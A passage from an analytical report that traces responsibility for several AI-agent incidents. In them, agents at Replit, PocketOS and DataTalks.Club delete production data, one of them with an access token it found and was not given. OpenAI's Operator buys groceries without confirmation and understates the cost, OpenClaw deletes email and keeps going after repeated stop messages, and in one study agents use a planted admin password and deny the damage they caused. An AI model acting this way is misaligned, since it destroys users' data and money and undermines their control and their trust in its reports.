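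Lemkin's mistaken belief in the agent concerned recovery and did not cause the deletion, but it could have made the loss permanent. He told Nolan that "all AI's 'lie'" and that he would now challenge such a claim. That is a sensible rule for the future, but it is harder to blame him for not following it in July, when Replit's own agent had answered a question about Replit's own product. Replit was in a much better position to prevent the error, since it had the documentation and had not made sure that the agent could use it.

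### The four answers

Lemkin's reasons were the most directly relevant to the deletion. He wanted to keep his records and wanted no changes for the time being. The people listed in the database had an interest in their details being handled properly. Replit had a duty to protect its customers' data and a commercial reason to keep its product simple. This answer is close to certain because it depends on people's roles and on what Lemkin wrote at the time.

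The agent followed his wish to have an application built, but it almost certainly acted against both the freeze and his wish to keep the data. The freeze instruction likely reached the agent and failed to control what it did, though this is not proven. Without the session's records, we can only guess whether the agent also misread an empty result or followed some standing instruction from Replit.

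Replit's leadership could have known before July 2025 that the agent was able to delete live data, and the engineers who designed the shared database almost certainly did know. Confidence in both judgments is high because Masad and SaaStr describe the same design. Lemkin could have known that his records were at risk, though not why. That judgment is less certain and depends on how much one expects of a customer who cannot program.

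Masad, at least, could see that others would hold him and Replit to account, given whom the company sold to and what it promised them. A complete responsibility gap is therefore unlikely. Confidence is moderate because the evidence shows what he was in a position to understand, not what he actually considered, and nobody has publicly identified the person who decided that one database was enough.

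## Two more database deletions, at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club

Replit supplied the agent, the hosting and the database, so one company had designed everything that failed Lemkin. In the deletions at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club in early 2026, each customer had combined products from several companies himself. That makes the tracing test harder to apply, because the people who understood one product could know little about how the customer used it with another.

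### PocketOS

Jer Crane founded PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The company kept its data with the hosting provider Railway on a volume, a disk that a cloud provider attaches to a customer's program. It used the Cursor agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for coding, which made PocketOS the deployer, Cursor the provider and Anthropic the model developer. Railway also belongs in the chain of people, although it did not supply the agent, because it built the system the agent acted on and issued the token.

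Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026, which fits the "Friday afternoon" in the post Crane published on X the next day. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found that its login details did not work. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services. With it, the agent sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. The API deleted the volume that held the production database without asking for confirmation. The backups disappeared too; Railway's documentation said that "wiping a volume deletes all backups".

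On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, then spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

PocketOS got its missing data back on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying the restoration took 30 minutes. They were counting from when they made contact. Crane had tagged Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the data, which is what Crane believed when he wrote his post.

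### What Crane had asked the agent to do

Nobody has published the instruction that started the task. Leung and colleagues write that the agent was "reportedly instructed not to touch production", but Crane's post doesn't mention this. He says only that PocketOS had written safety rules into the project's settings. The agent later quoted two rules, never to guess and never to run destructive "git commands" unless the user asked for them. Developers use Git to store versions of their code, so a request to a hosting company is not a git command. The agent violated the purpose of that rule, but arguably not its wording.

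Railway agrees with Crane on the main point, that the agent "wasn't told to delete a database", as Abdelwahab wrote on the company's blog in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had been "granted" a token with full permissions, which seems to conflict with this. Abdelwahab's version is more exact and matches Crane's account that the agent found the token on the user's machine. So PocketOS had given the agent access to a machine that happened to hold a powerful token.

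The best-supported account is therefore that somebody at PocketOS gave the agent a routine task in the staging environment, with general rules about caution and no known rule about production. Leung and colleagues are right that a written ban would not have been an enforceable boundary, but this case isn't evidence that an agent broke one.

### A mistake about staging

The agent's actions are consistent with trying to get the staging task past a login problem. It wrote afterward that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. An agent's explanation of its own actions is weak evidence, but this one fits the task, and nothing else on the public record contradicts it. If the explanation is right, the agent was mistaken about what the deletion would affect. Rerunning the task with a note that the volume held live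 customer data would test this, but nobody has published such a rerun.

Even if the agent had guessed correctly, the deletion would not have been acceptable, because nobody had asked it to delete a staging volume and it used a token that Crane had made for another job. So the system failed to track Crane's reasons in two ways, since it disregarded the limits of the task and was wrong about what the volume contained. Only the mistake about the volume explains why the customers lost their bookings.

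Railway's software also affected whether the outcome matched Crane's wishes. When a customer deletes a volume through Railway's website, the company waits 48 hours so that the customer can change their mind. An earlier blog post by Abdelwahab describes the program that schedules these deletions, which delays them by default. The agent's API call bypassed the delay and deleted the volume at once. Abdelwahab explains that customers' automated scripts relied on the API carrying out any authenticated request. That works when whoever holds a token is doing what its owner wants, but here the agent was not. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API, which protects customers even when an agent misreads something.

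### Who knew about the token and the backups

Crane wrote that PocketOS had "no idea" the token could delete a volume and would never have stored it if it had known. He also complained that Railway offered no way to limit a token, so each one had full power over the account. Abdelwahab disagrees that tokens could not be limited, and lists some restricted to one workspace or to a single environment within a project. He says that "the right scope existed" but that Railway's steps for creating a token did not make clear which to pick.

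Both seem partly right. Crane was wrong that every token had full power, because narrower ones existed. But the workspace and project tokens on Railway's list differ in how much of the account they cover, and Abdelwahab does not say that they limit which operations the holder can perform. If Crane needed to change web addresses in production, even the narrowest of these tokens might have let its holder delete production volumes. Crane therefore still had good reason to demand tokens limited by operation.

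It is also unclear what happened to the backups. Crane took the documentation to mean that they were stored on the same volume as the data and were deleted with it. Abdelwahab says that the request deleted the records of the backups, which made them "look unavailable" to the customer, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Either way, PocketOS could not reach its backups once the volume was deleted, and Crane could have learned this from one sentence in the documentation.

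The scores below, on the illustrative scale from 0 to 3 where 2 is a pass, are again judgments from public evidence.

| Person | What the token could do | What happened to backups | Reason to expect blame | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway's API designers | Knew | Knew | Sold hosting for live data | 2 |
| Cursor's product staff | Knew that agents could run destructive commands, but not what this token allowed | Could not know | Advertised guardrails for production | 2, with low confidence |
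| Crane | Did not know, and Railway made it hard to see | Did not know, but could have read it | Ran a service that other firms depended on | 1 or 2 |
| Anthropic's staff | Could not know | Could not know | Did not choose the tools or the access | 1 |

The result for Railway is the most secure. Its staff had built the API and knew that it deleted immediately, while the website did not. They also knew that agents were using the platform, since the company had promoted a connection for them on 23 April, the day before the deletion. Cooper himself may not have known how the API behaved. By Crane's account, Cooper's first reaction was that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". But Cooper's statement to ABC News said that the improvements to the platform were already under development before the incident. This suggests that somebody at Railway had seen the need for them, which is better evidence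 than a quick repair after the loss, like Replit's.

Cursor's staff could not have known about this token, but they only needed to know that an agent on a programmer's computer might use any credential it found there to destroy something. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as describing guardrails against actions that could "alter or destroy production environments", so someone at Cursor had foreseen this kind of harm. He also cites a Cursor employee who admitted in December 2025 that there was a critical bug in the mode that should stop the agent from acting. This account lacks Cursor's side. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's article contains no reply from either.

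Crane does not say whether Cursor was set to ask before it ran commands, and the answer could change both Cursor's score and Crane's. If it asked and somebody at PocketOS clicked "approve", that person could have stopped the request, though Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that most people would have missed it. If PocketOS had switched the prompts off, Crane or an employee had accepted a risk that Crane's post does not mention. If Cursor ran the command without asking despite a setting that should have stopped it, Cursor would have most of the explaining to do.

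### Whether it was Crane's own fault

Many readers of Crane's post blamed only him. He had stored a powerful token where an agent could find it and kept no current copy of his customers' data elsewhere. Alvim (2026), in *Bad Vibes*, wrote that Crane should be ashamed of the mistake, and doubly ashamed of trying to shift responsibility for his own decisions onto "high-tech code-autocomplete". He added that an agent can no more confess than a beetle walking on a keyboard can.

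Alvim is right about the word "confessed" in Crane's title but less fair about where Crane puts the blame. As TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* noted, Crane gave more weight to the systems around the model than to the model's own behaviour. His closing summary names a Cursor failure, a Railway failure and a backup-architecture failure, which also concerns Railway's design. Both companies have staff who can answer for these failures. Crane didn't use the software as an excuse, but he listed no failure of his own.

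Crane argues that PocketOS did what the vendors recommend. It paid for the most capable model, wrote safety rules into its settings and used a widely marketed tool. He told ABC News, "I thought we were protected." A driver who causes a crash can still hold the carmaker responsible for an airbag that did not open, because airbags are meant to protect people when somebody makes a mistake. Similarly, Crane's carelessness with a token does not excuse Railway for an API with no delay, or Cursor if its guardrails did not work as advertised.

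But the comparison also shows where Crane's defence fails, since a driver still has to look at the road. PocketOS held records that other businesses needed every morning, and its newest usable copy was three months old. The company could therefore make or keep a backup that survived the loss of the volume, but it had not kept one up to date. A daily copy held elsewhere would have protected the customers against a rogue agent, a careless employee or a failure at Railway, and Crane did not need to understand the token to see that. He shares responsibility for the loss, mainly because of the backups and secondarily because of the token, but it was not entirely his fault, because other people could have prevented it and knew more about the danger.

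### DataTalks.Club

Two months earlier, Alexey Grigorev had lost a production database while watching the agent work. He runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses in data engineering, and its platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Code, so Anthropic was both provider and model developer, and Grigorev was both deployer and user.

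The damage was done through Terraform, a tool that sets up servers, networks and databases from a written description. Terraform records everything it has built in a state file. The command "terraform plan" shows what it would change, "terraform apply" makes the changes, and "terraform destroy" removes everything listed in the state file.

Grigorev (2026) describes the evening of 26 February step by step in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. He wanted to move a second website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Claude advised him to keep it separate from the course platform, but he put both in one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

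At about ten in the evening Grigorev had Claude run the plan and then apply it. He had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing servers and began to build new ones. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process, but some duplicates already existed. He told Claude to work out which resources were new and which belonged to production, because he wanted to delete only the duplicates.

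While Claude was deleting duplicates one by one, he fetched the old Terraform folder, including its state file, and pointed Claude to it for comparison. Claude unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one without his noticing. Claude then wrote that it could not continue that way and would use `terraform destroy` instead, which would be "cleaner and simpler". That sounded logical to him, since Terraform had created the duplicates, and he let the command run.

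The old file listed the course platform, so the command removed the live site's database, network and servers, along with the automatic snapshots. One table in the database held 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev paid for faster AWS support, which added about 10 per cent to his bill. AWS staff found a snapshot on their side that he could not see, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

Reports of the cause have left out part of this sequence. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but if the same command had run with the state file Terraform made that evening, it would have removed only the duplicates. The file that replaced it was older, and people often call it outdated, but it listed the live platform's parts accurately, so the command could find and remove all of them.

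That comparison makes the tracking failure easier to classify than most. The command that destroyed the platform would have done what Grigorev wanted if a different file had been in place, so the agent was pursuing his aim of removing duplicates but was wrong about what the command would affect. Claude had received his instruction to spare production and had apparently followed it while deleting resources individually, but nothing in the method it switched to preserved that limit. Baum and colleagues' escalation triggers would have helped, because the agent had a natural point to stop and ask when it could not continue by the agreed method.

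### What Grigorev reviewed and approved

Grigorev made or allowed four decisions that evening, with different amounts of information.

| Decision | What he saw | What he missed |
|---|---|---|
| Share one setup between two sites | Claude's advice against it | Nothing, as far as he reports |
| Apply the plan | The list of changes, once the changes had begun | The missing state file |
| Hand over the old folder | What he was copying | That Claude had made its state file the current one |
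| Let "destroy" run | Claude's reason for using it | The list of what it would remove |

He therefore accepted the command without checking its target. Normally Terraform shows what it is about to remove and waits for the user to type "yes". In his timeline he mentions an "auto-approve" command, which skips this wait. After the loss he switched off all of Claude Code's permissions, including automatic execution, so he had evidently let it run commands by itself before. He never describes clicking to approve the destroy command, but writes that he "didn't stop the agent".

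In dsr12's Hacker News thread *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (2026), a commenter called grizmaldi argued that plan and apply are separate so that the plan can be checked first, whoever types the commands. The criticism is sound, and Grigorev made much the same point in his own list of errors, writing that he had delegated the plan, the apply and the destroy, which "removed the last safety layer". Tom's Hardware blamed the loss on improper supervision for similar reasons.

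He was also unusually well placed to supervise. According to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he teaches Terraform in his courses. He knew what destroy does and could have read its list in a few minutes. He had also been warned about an hour earlier, when the missing state file caused Terraform to build duplicates. On the scale used above, he scores at least a 2 for knowledge, because he didn't know about the swapped file but could easily have found out. He scores a 3 for accountability, because he founded the platform and students were finishing a course on it.

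### Why Grigorev blamed himself and Crane did not

Grigorev wrote, "This incident was my fault," while Crane wrote that two vendors had made his loss "inevitable". What each man could see partly justifies the difference. Grigorev watched the session, read the agent's announcement of a command he understood, and had time to stop it. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds and nothing indicated how much the token could do. The suppliers' systems also differed. AWS support told Grigorev that the request was clearly an instruction to delete everything, so Amazon's software worked as documented, whereas Railway's API lacked a delay that the company's website had.

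The two men also had different incentives to admit fault. When Crane posted, he had angry customers and had already contacted lawyers, and an admission might have cost him money. Grigorev was writing for readers of a technical newsletter, where a frank account of an error does a teacher little harm. An investigator should therefore give little weight to either man's verdict on himself. Applying the tests gives a result similar to Grigorev's own, because of what he knew beforehand, but different from Crane's, because Crane could have protected his customers' data even though he misunderstood the token.

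Both men made the mistake of relying on backups they had never tried to restore under the conditions that mattered, and they learned only after the loss that deleting the data could also delete the backups. Grigorev now keeps copies outside Terraform's control. Every night an automated job restores the latest backup to a new database and checks that the database is readable. He also reviews each plan and runs every destructive command himself.

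In July 2026, *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* (Antipov, 2026) reported a similar loss, based on a single developer's Reddit post. According to the post, Claude Opus 5 treated a live database as a disposable test copy and wiped all 22 of its tables.

### What decides the damage

In all three deletions, at Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, a copy that the agent couldn't reach saved most or all of the data. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (November 2026) draw this conclusion in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database, what decides the damage?* After registering their hypotheses, they also tested experimentally how much the damage depends on the model, the agent's permissions and the database engine (the program that stores the data).

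In one part of the study, the team used no AI and instead ran 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table or deleting every row, as scripts on four common database engines. Without any preparation, almost every mistake permanently destroyed data on all four. The engines differed on only one of the 21 mistakes that the team could compare, where PostgreSQL and SQLite could undo a deletion that MySQL and MariaDB could not. With the minimum backup that each vendor recommends, none of the mistakes caused permanent loss of the protected rows. This mainly confirms that the recommended backups work, because the team made each one just before the mistake, when there was no newer data to lose.

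In the other part, an agent worked on tasks that contained a hazard. In one task, the user complained that staging was full of leftovers from old tests and asked the agent to clean it up for the next day. Six small models ran 9,468 trials on nine engines. The team marked every fiftieth record as protected and counted a trial as a loss if the agent destroyed or altered protected records without being asked to and the engine's own undo could not restore them. Some agents had the access given in the engine's quick-start guide, while others had restricted accounts based on the vendor's advice to give each user only the permissions needed.

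The table gives the share of trials with losses for five of the engines, from 432 trials in each setting.

| Engine | Any loss before undo | Permanent loss | Permanent loss of original records | The same, with restricted account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 14.4% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| ClickHouse | 15.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 13.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 15.3% | 7.2% | 6.7% |
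| Valkey | 13.2% | 13.2% | 11.1% | 0% |

The agents did about as much damage on Cassandra as on PostgreSQL, but Cassandra takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, so nearly all of the damage there was reversible. Railway's 48-hour delay works on the same principle. Restricted accounts helped only where they blocked the operation that caused the loss. On Valkey they blocked the commands that empty a whole database, but on PostgreSQL and MySQL they still let the agent delete rows, and agents that could not empty a table sometimes deleted its rows instead.

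Permanent loss also varied by model. With full access, it ranged from 3.0 per cent for one model to 16.8 per cent for another, about as wide a range as between engines. In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss, agents lost only a spare copy of the orders table kept beside the original. Most of these trials came from a task that told the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the copy, so deleting it was closer to obedience than to error. This is a good reason not to keep the only backup where an agent has been told to tidy up.

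One finding closely resembles what happened at PocketOS. The team planted an administrator's password in a table. Agents with restricted accounts saw the password in 106 trials and used it in 24. In 18 of those 24, the agent's own account did not permit its task. So an agent that is refused and finds a stronger credential will sometimes use it. However, the team counted these cases after seeing the results, and no agent found the password in the one task designed to test this behaviour. Agents in that task guessed at administrator accounts in 127 of 288 trials, without success.

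After at least one in five damaging trials, a user would have had no usable description of what had happened, usually because the agent reached its step limit before it could write a report. At least 4 per cent of the reports that agents did write missed or denied the damage.

These rates do not carry over directly to Cursor or Claude Code. The models were small enough to run on a laptop, and Kaya and colleagues tested no commercial agent. Trials of the same task tended to end alike, which leaves only about a dozen independent tasks per engine. The team discloses that it makes a database tool, and nobody outside the team checked the scoring program by hand. Most importantly, the agents could send commands only to the database. At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, one request removed the database together with the disk or servers underneath it, so restricting the agent's database account would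 not have prevented either loss. The comparable precaution there is a token that cannot delete, or a provider that delays deletion.

### The four answers

At PocketOS, Crane's reasons were the most directly relevant to the deletion. He wanted the staging task done and his customers' records kept safe. The rental firms and the people waiting for cars had the most to lose, and their interests counted through Crane's duty to them and Railway's duty to Crane. This answer is close to certain.

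The agent tried to finish the task as wanted but went against the wish to keep the data, probably because it treated a live volume as a staging one. That explanation is moderately certain, since it rests on the agent's own account and the kind of task it was doing. It is more certain that nobody asked for any deletion.

Railway's engineers knew that a token of this kind could delete live data at once, and the company's documentation described how a deletion affected backups. Crane knew neither fact. He could easily have learned about the backups, but the token's power was harder to discover. Cursor's staff probably knew that their agent might misuse a credential.

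The people who ran Railway's platform could see that customers would hold them to account, because they sold it for live data and were encouraging its use by agents. That is enough for tracing, with fairly high confidence, although nobody has identified who left the API without a delay. Crane could also see that his own customers would ask him for an explanation.

At DataTalks.Club, the reasons that mattered were Grigorev's wish to remove only the duplicates and his students' interest in keeping their work. He had also wanted to save a few dollars, which shaped the set-up but was not a reason to delete anything.

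The agent acted on the wish to remove the duplicates, but it broke the limit on that removal by running the command with a file that listed the live platform. This judgment depends on one man's account, but confidence in it is high because the file's contents explain exactly what disappeared.

Grigorev knew what the command did and could have checked its target before it ran. Anthropic's staff knew in general that Claude Code would run destructive commands for a user who allowed it, but only Grigorev could have known what this one would remove.

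He could also see that his students would hold him to account. Tracing succeeds through him with high confidence. His public apology adds little to that finding, because he already had the expertise and the role before the loss.

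## Assistants that bought groceries and deleted email without asking

Crane and Grigorev ran software businesses and lost data through professional tools. People who use agents as personal assistants face similar risks, usually without a staging copy or a clear idea of what a login lets the agent do. Providers rely heavily on a promise that the agent will ask before doing anything serious. In February 2025, OpenAI's assistant spent a user's money without asking. A year later, an open-source assistant deleted a user's email after she had told it to wait for her approval.

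### The eggs

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a "research preview" for subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan. Operator had its own web browser, which it used by looking at screenshots of pages, moving a cursor, clicking and typing. OpenAI was the model developer and provider, and each subscriber was the deployer and user.

The Washington Post column *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) describes Geoffrey Fowler's week of trying out Operator. He asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. Operator needed his logins to search grocery delivery services, and he didn't think about the credit cards saved in those accounts. It found a dozen eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, which had a minimum order of $20. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart, another delivery service.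 He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. The AI Incident Database dates the purchase to 7 February.

| Charge | Amount |
|---|---|
| A dozen large white eggs | $13.19 |
| Delivery fee | $7.99 |
| Service fees | $4.00 |
| Tip | $3.00 |
| Priority fee | $3.00 |
| Bag fee | $0.25 |
| Total | $31.43 |

Operator reported the purchase afterward but gave the total as $19.68. Fowler thought that Instacart's checkout screen had probably obscured some of the fees.

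### Finding and buying

Fowler seems to have wanted a price comparison, though his message could be read as an order. He wrote "find", and he later told Operator to add eggs to the cart in order to check a price. He had also supplied an address and logins and asked for eggs he could "have delivered", and a human assistant who heard the same words over the phone might have bought them. But the logins don't show consent to buy, since Operator had asked for them so it could do the search.

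OpenAI also had a rule that covered the ambiguity. In *Introducing Operator* (2025), it wrote that Operator "should ask for approval" before any significant action, "such as submitting an order". The system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider places in the model's context, contained the same rule. It required the user's final confirmation before the model submitted a purchase, but not before it added items to a cart. The security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained a copy of the prompt, and the software developer Simon Willison published an extract on 26 January (Willison, 2025, *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*). Operator should therefore have asked even if it had interpreted Fowler's request as an instruction to buy.

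The rule had almost certainly reached the agent, unless OpenAI removed it in the twelve days before the purchase. This is therefore most likely a case of an instruction that reached the agent but did not control what it did. But Operator may also have misread the page. When Fowler asked it to look for a cheaper internet plan, it reported one for $13 a month because it had missed the minus sign in "-$13", which was the difference from his current bill. At the checkout, it could similarly have mistaken the final button for one that led to another step. Its screenshots of the checkout would help distinguish the two explanations.

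The price also suggests that Operator failed at the task it did have, since the Instacart eggs cost more than twice as much as Mercato's. Mercato's $20 minimum order makes that comparison a little unfair. Fowler would have needed four cartons, at $23.96 before fees, so Mercato would have been cheaper overall only if its fees came to less than $7.47. Operator abandoned the check that would have answered this. The priority fee is clearer evidence, because Fowler hadn't asked for speed and paying extra for it conflicts with any reading of "cheapest".

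### What OpenAI knew about the safeguard

On the day of the release, OpenAI also published its *Operator System Card* (2025), a report on safety tests. Testers first ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling expected use, such as purchases and email management. It made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Five were irreversible to some degree or possibly severe, including a wrong item in a food delivery order.

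OpenAI then trained the model to ask for confirmation before risky actions, and gave completing a purchase as an example. On 607 tasks in 20 categories, the model asked in 92 per cent of the cases where it should have. The company estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90 per cent. So two weeks before the egg purchase, OpenAI knew that Operator skipped about one needed confirmation in twelve. The 92 per cent is an average, and the rate for purchases may have been higher or lower.

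For the tracing test, this is better evidence than the Replit or PocketOS cases provide, because OpenAI had measured the weakness and published the result before the loss. The figure also gave OpenAI a reason to extend a precaution it already had. On sites such as email services, Operator's "watch mode" paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page. Fowler had walked away from his computer, so watch mode would probably have prevented the purchase if OpenAI had applied it to grocery checkouts. Operator was also supposed to hand the browser to the user for entering payment details, but that didn't help because Instacart already had his card.

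In OpenAI's defence, it limited the preview to a small group of paying users, published the 92 per cent figure and warned that "no system is flawless". It could argue that Fowler had the same information as its own staff. But the figure was in a technical document, while OpenAI told customers in its announcement that Operator was trained to ensure that its user "is always in control". The warning was too general to suggest a precaution, but a customer who knew that the agent skipped one confirmation in twelve might have removed his saved card.

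Fowler was better placed than most customers to foresee a mistake, because he writes about technology for a living and had watched Operator make other mistakes that week. He could have stayed at his desk, and he accepts that he overlooked the saved cards. Still, he could reasonably expect the agent to ask before paying, because its maker had announced that it should.

OpenAI knew the safeguard was imperfect, so the tracing condition is met if one person both knew this and had reason to expect blame. The credits in *Introducing Operator* include a lead for "Safety and Model Readiness". Whoever held that role must have known the test results and could expect questions if a safeguard failed. This is a fairly safe inference from the job title.

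Satisfying the condition doesn't mean OpenAI was wrong to release Operator. A company can reasonably sell an assistant that sometimes buys the wrong groceries if its customers know this. OpenAI is more open to criticism for giving customers the promise but not the figure. When Fowler reported the purchase, the company said Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. It added that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", so this was apparently not the only case.

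### Whether later versions ask

In May 2025 OpenAI replaced the model behind Operator. OpenAI (2025) reported that the new model asked for confirmation in 94 per cent of the cases where it should have, and in all the financial transactions in the test set. The company did not say how many transactions the set included. If the 607 tasks were spread evenly over the 20 categories, there would be about 30 in each, too few to rule out a failure rate of several per cent.

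AARP's *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?* describes purchases that went as OpenAI had promised. A reporter for AARP, the American organisation for older people, used Operator to shop for a laptop, a family's flights and groceries. Each time, the agent stopped before paying and waited for permission, and it also asked whether he would accept a different brand of plant-based hot dogs. His experience doesn't show that OpenAI had fixed the problem, because an agent that skips 8 per cent of confirmations would still complete three purchases without skipping one 78 per cent of the time.

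In July 2025 OpenAI moved Operator's functions into ChatGPT under the name "ChatGPT agent". According to AARP, the company said the new agent would ask before actions with real-world consequences, such as a purchase, and refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers. OpenAI had made much the same promise before. Its value depends on how reliably the model follows these rules and how carefully users read the requests for approval. Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts suggests that many users don't read them carefully.

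### Who pays for a purchase nobody approved

US law protects people against unauthorised card payments, but the definitions don't suit agents well. Under the Truth in Lending Act, a credit card charge is unauthorised if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority to use the card and the cardholder received no benefit. Fowler had a good argument on actual authority because he had asked only for a search. Apparent authority depends on how the purchase looked from outside, and to Instacart it looked like a logged-in customer ordering with a saved card. Fowler also received the eggs, which counts as a benefit even if he didn't want them at that price.

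Winning the argument might not have helped him much, because the Act allows a bank to charge the cardholder up to $50 for unauthorised use, which is more than the eggs cost, although the large card networks usually waive this. Debit cards come under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which generally doesn't count a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave the payer the means of access, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. A user who logs an agent in to an account may therefore have less protection than someone whose card was stolen. Congress passed both Acts decades before software could make purchases, and both describe unauthorised use as the act of a person, so lawyers can also argue about whether they cover an agent's purchases.

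Card companies are trying to put a check outside the agent. Mark Nelsen, Visa's head of consumer products, told AARP that an agent would get a card number only it could use, and that the shopper's instructions would be logged and matched against the purchase before it went through. This check might have stopped the egg purchase, because "find" doesn't match a payment. But the matching software would have to determine whether "find" meant "buy", the same judgment Operator had to make. The system had not yet handled any purchases when Nelsen described it.

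Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, propose that providers deposit money to back their promises. The provider writes the promise as a rule that a program can check, such as a ban on payments above a limit. If the user complains and the records show a breach, the deposit pays out automatically. Their system caught a violation in 63.6 per cent of the test runs that contained one, and in 79.8 per cent when they changed the agents to record permissions and sensitive actions as separate data rather than only in the conversation. The system also raised false alarms at a rate of about 7 per cent. The scheme suits a rule like "ask before buying", where an approval is either in the record or not, better than one like "find the cheapest", where somebody has to judge which offers to compare.

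### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini at home and giving it instructions through a messaging app on her phone. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) names Peter Steinberger as OpenClaw's developer. His project was therefore the provider, and Yue was both deployer and user.

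Yue had used the agent on a small test inbox for weeks before she asked it to check her real one and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduced her posts and a screenshot of what followed. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut down its processes.

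Reports differ on how much email the agent deleted. The AI Incident Database describes an attempt, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the number in the hundreds. Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, told a technology conference that Yue had lost her entire inbox. This is probably an exaggeration, because the agent's note on one command limited that command to mail from before 15 February that was not on a "keep list". The note also describes moving messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for thirty days, so Yue could probably recover most of them.

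All of this evidence comes from Yue, and nobody else has published records of the session. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* raised the possibility that none of it happened, because she never tried the single word "stop". However, it seems unlikely that a director of alignment would invent a story that embarrassed her in front of millions of people.

### How the instruction was lost

Yue blamed compaction, in which an agent's software summarises earlier conversation when the context is nearly full. She wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that the summary left out her instruction to wait. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compared the process to saving a picture as a JPEG, which loses some detail each time. Yue had given her instruction only in the chat, but OpenClaw also keeps files on disk, including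 MEMORY.md, whose contents survive compaction.

If she is right, the agent no longer had her instruction when it deleted the email, although she had stated it clearly. The notes in the agent's commands fit this explanation, because they mention a cutoff date and a list of messages to keep but not approval, as one would expect if a summary had kept the task and dropped the condition.

Yue was not sure this was the whole cause. Someone suggested that other instructions had told the agent to act on its own initiative. She replied that she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in its files but might have missed one. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a session transcript on the user's computer stores each summary, so she could check the compaction theory herself. If the summary from that evening contains the instruction to wait, compaction isn't the explanation.

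Windows Central reports that the agent admitted violating Yue's instructions. But according to Tom's Hardware, she had mentioned those instructions when she asked what had happened, so the admission doesn't show that they were still in the agent's context when it deleted the mail.

Compaction can't explain why the agent carried on after Yue told it to stop, since it leaves the most recent messages intact. A likely reason is that none of her messages was the right command. People told her on X that OpenClaw has a built-in command, a plain "stop", that makes it abort whatever it is doing. Her messages all contained other words, so the software presumably passed them to the model as ordinary conversation, and they may have had to wait until the agent finished its current task. A frightened user is quite likely to type "Stop don't do anything", and the developers could have prepared for that.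 This was a second tracking failure, caused by the design of the stop command rather than the loss of an earlier instruction.

### Whether expertise was enough

Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success on the test inbox had made her overconfident. Her real inbox was larger, and a large inbox triggers compaction, so a trial on a full-sized copy could have revealed the danger where more success on the test inbox would not. She could also have given the agent read-only access to her mail, which Google allows and which was enough for the suggestions she had asked for.

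The information she lacked was public. OpenClaw's *Memory* (2026), a page dated 3 February, explained that the model only "remembers" what gets written to disk. It also described an automatic step that saves notes before compaction, which might have reassured a reader that her instruction was safe.

An OpenClaw maintainer who writes as VelvetShark later explained in *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass* that this step can fail when one large tool result fills the context before the agent has saved anything, and that the default margin is often too small to prevent this. A long inbox could easily produce such a result. VelvetShark also wrote that the project had fixed several compaction bugs in late February, and advised users to run version 2026.2.23 or later. Yue posted on February 23, the date in that version number, so a bug may have contributed. If so, even someone who had read the documentation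 carefully could have been misled.

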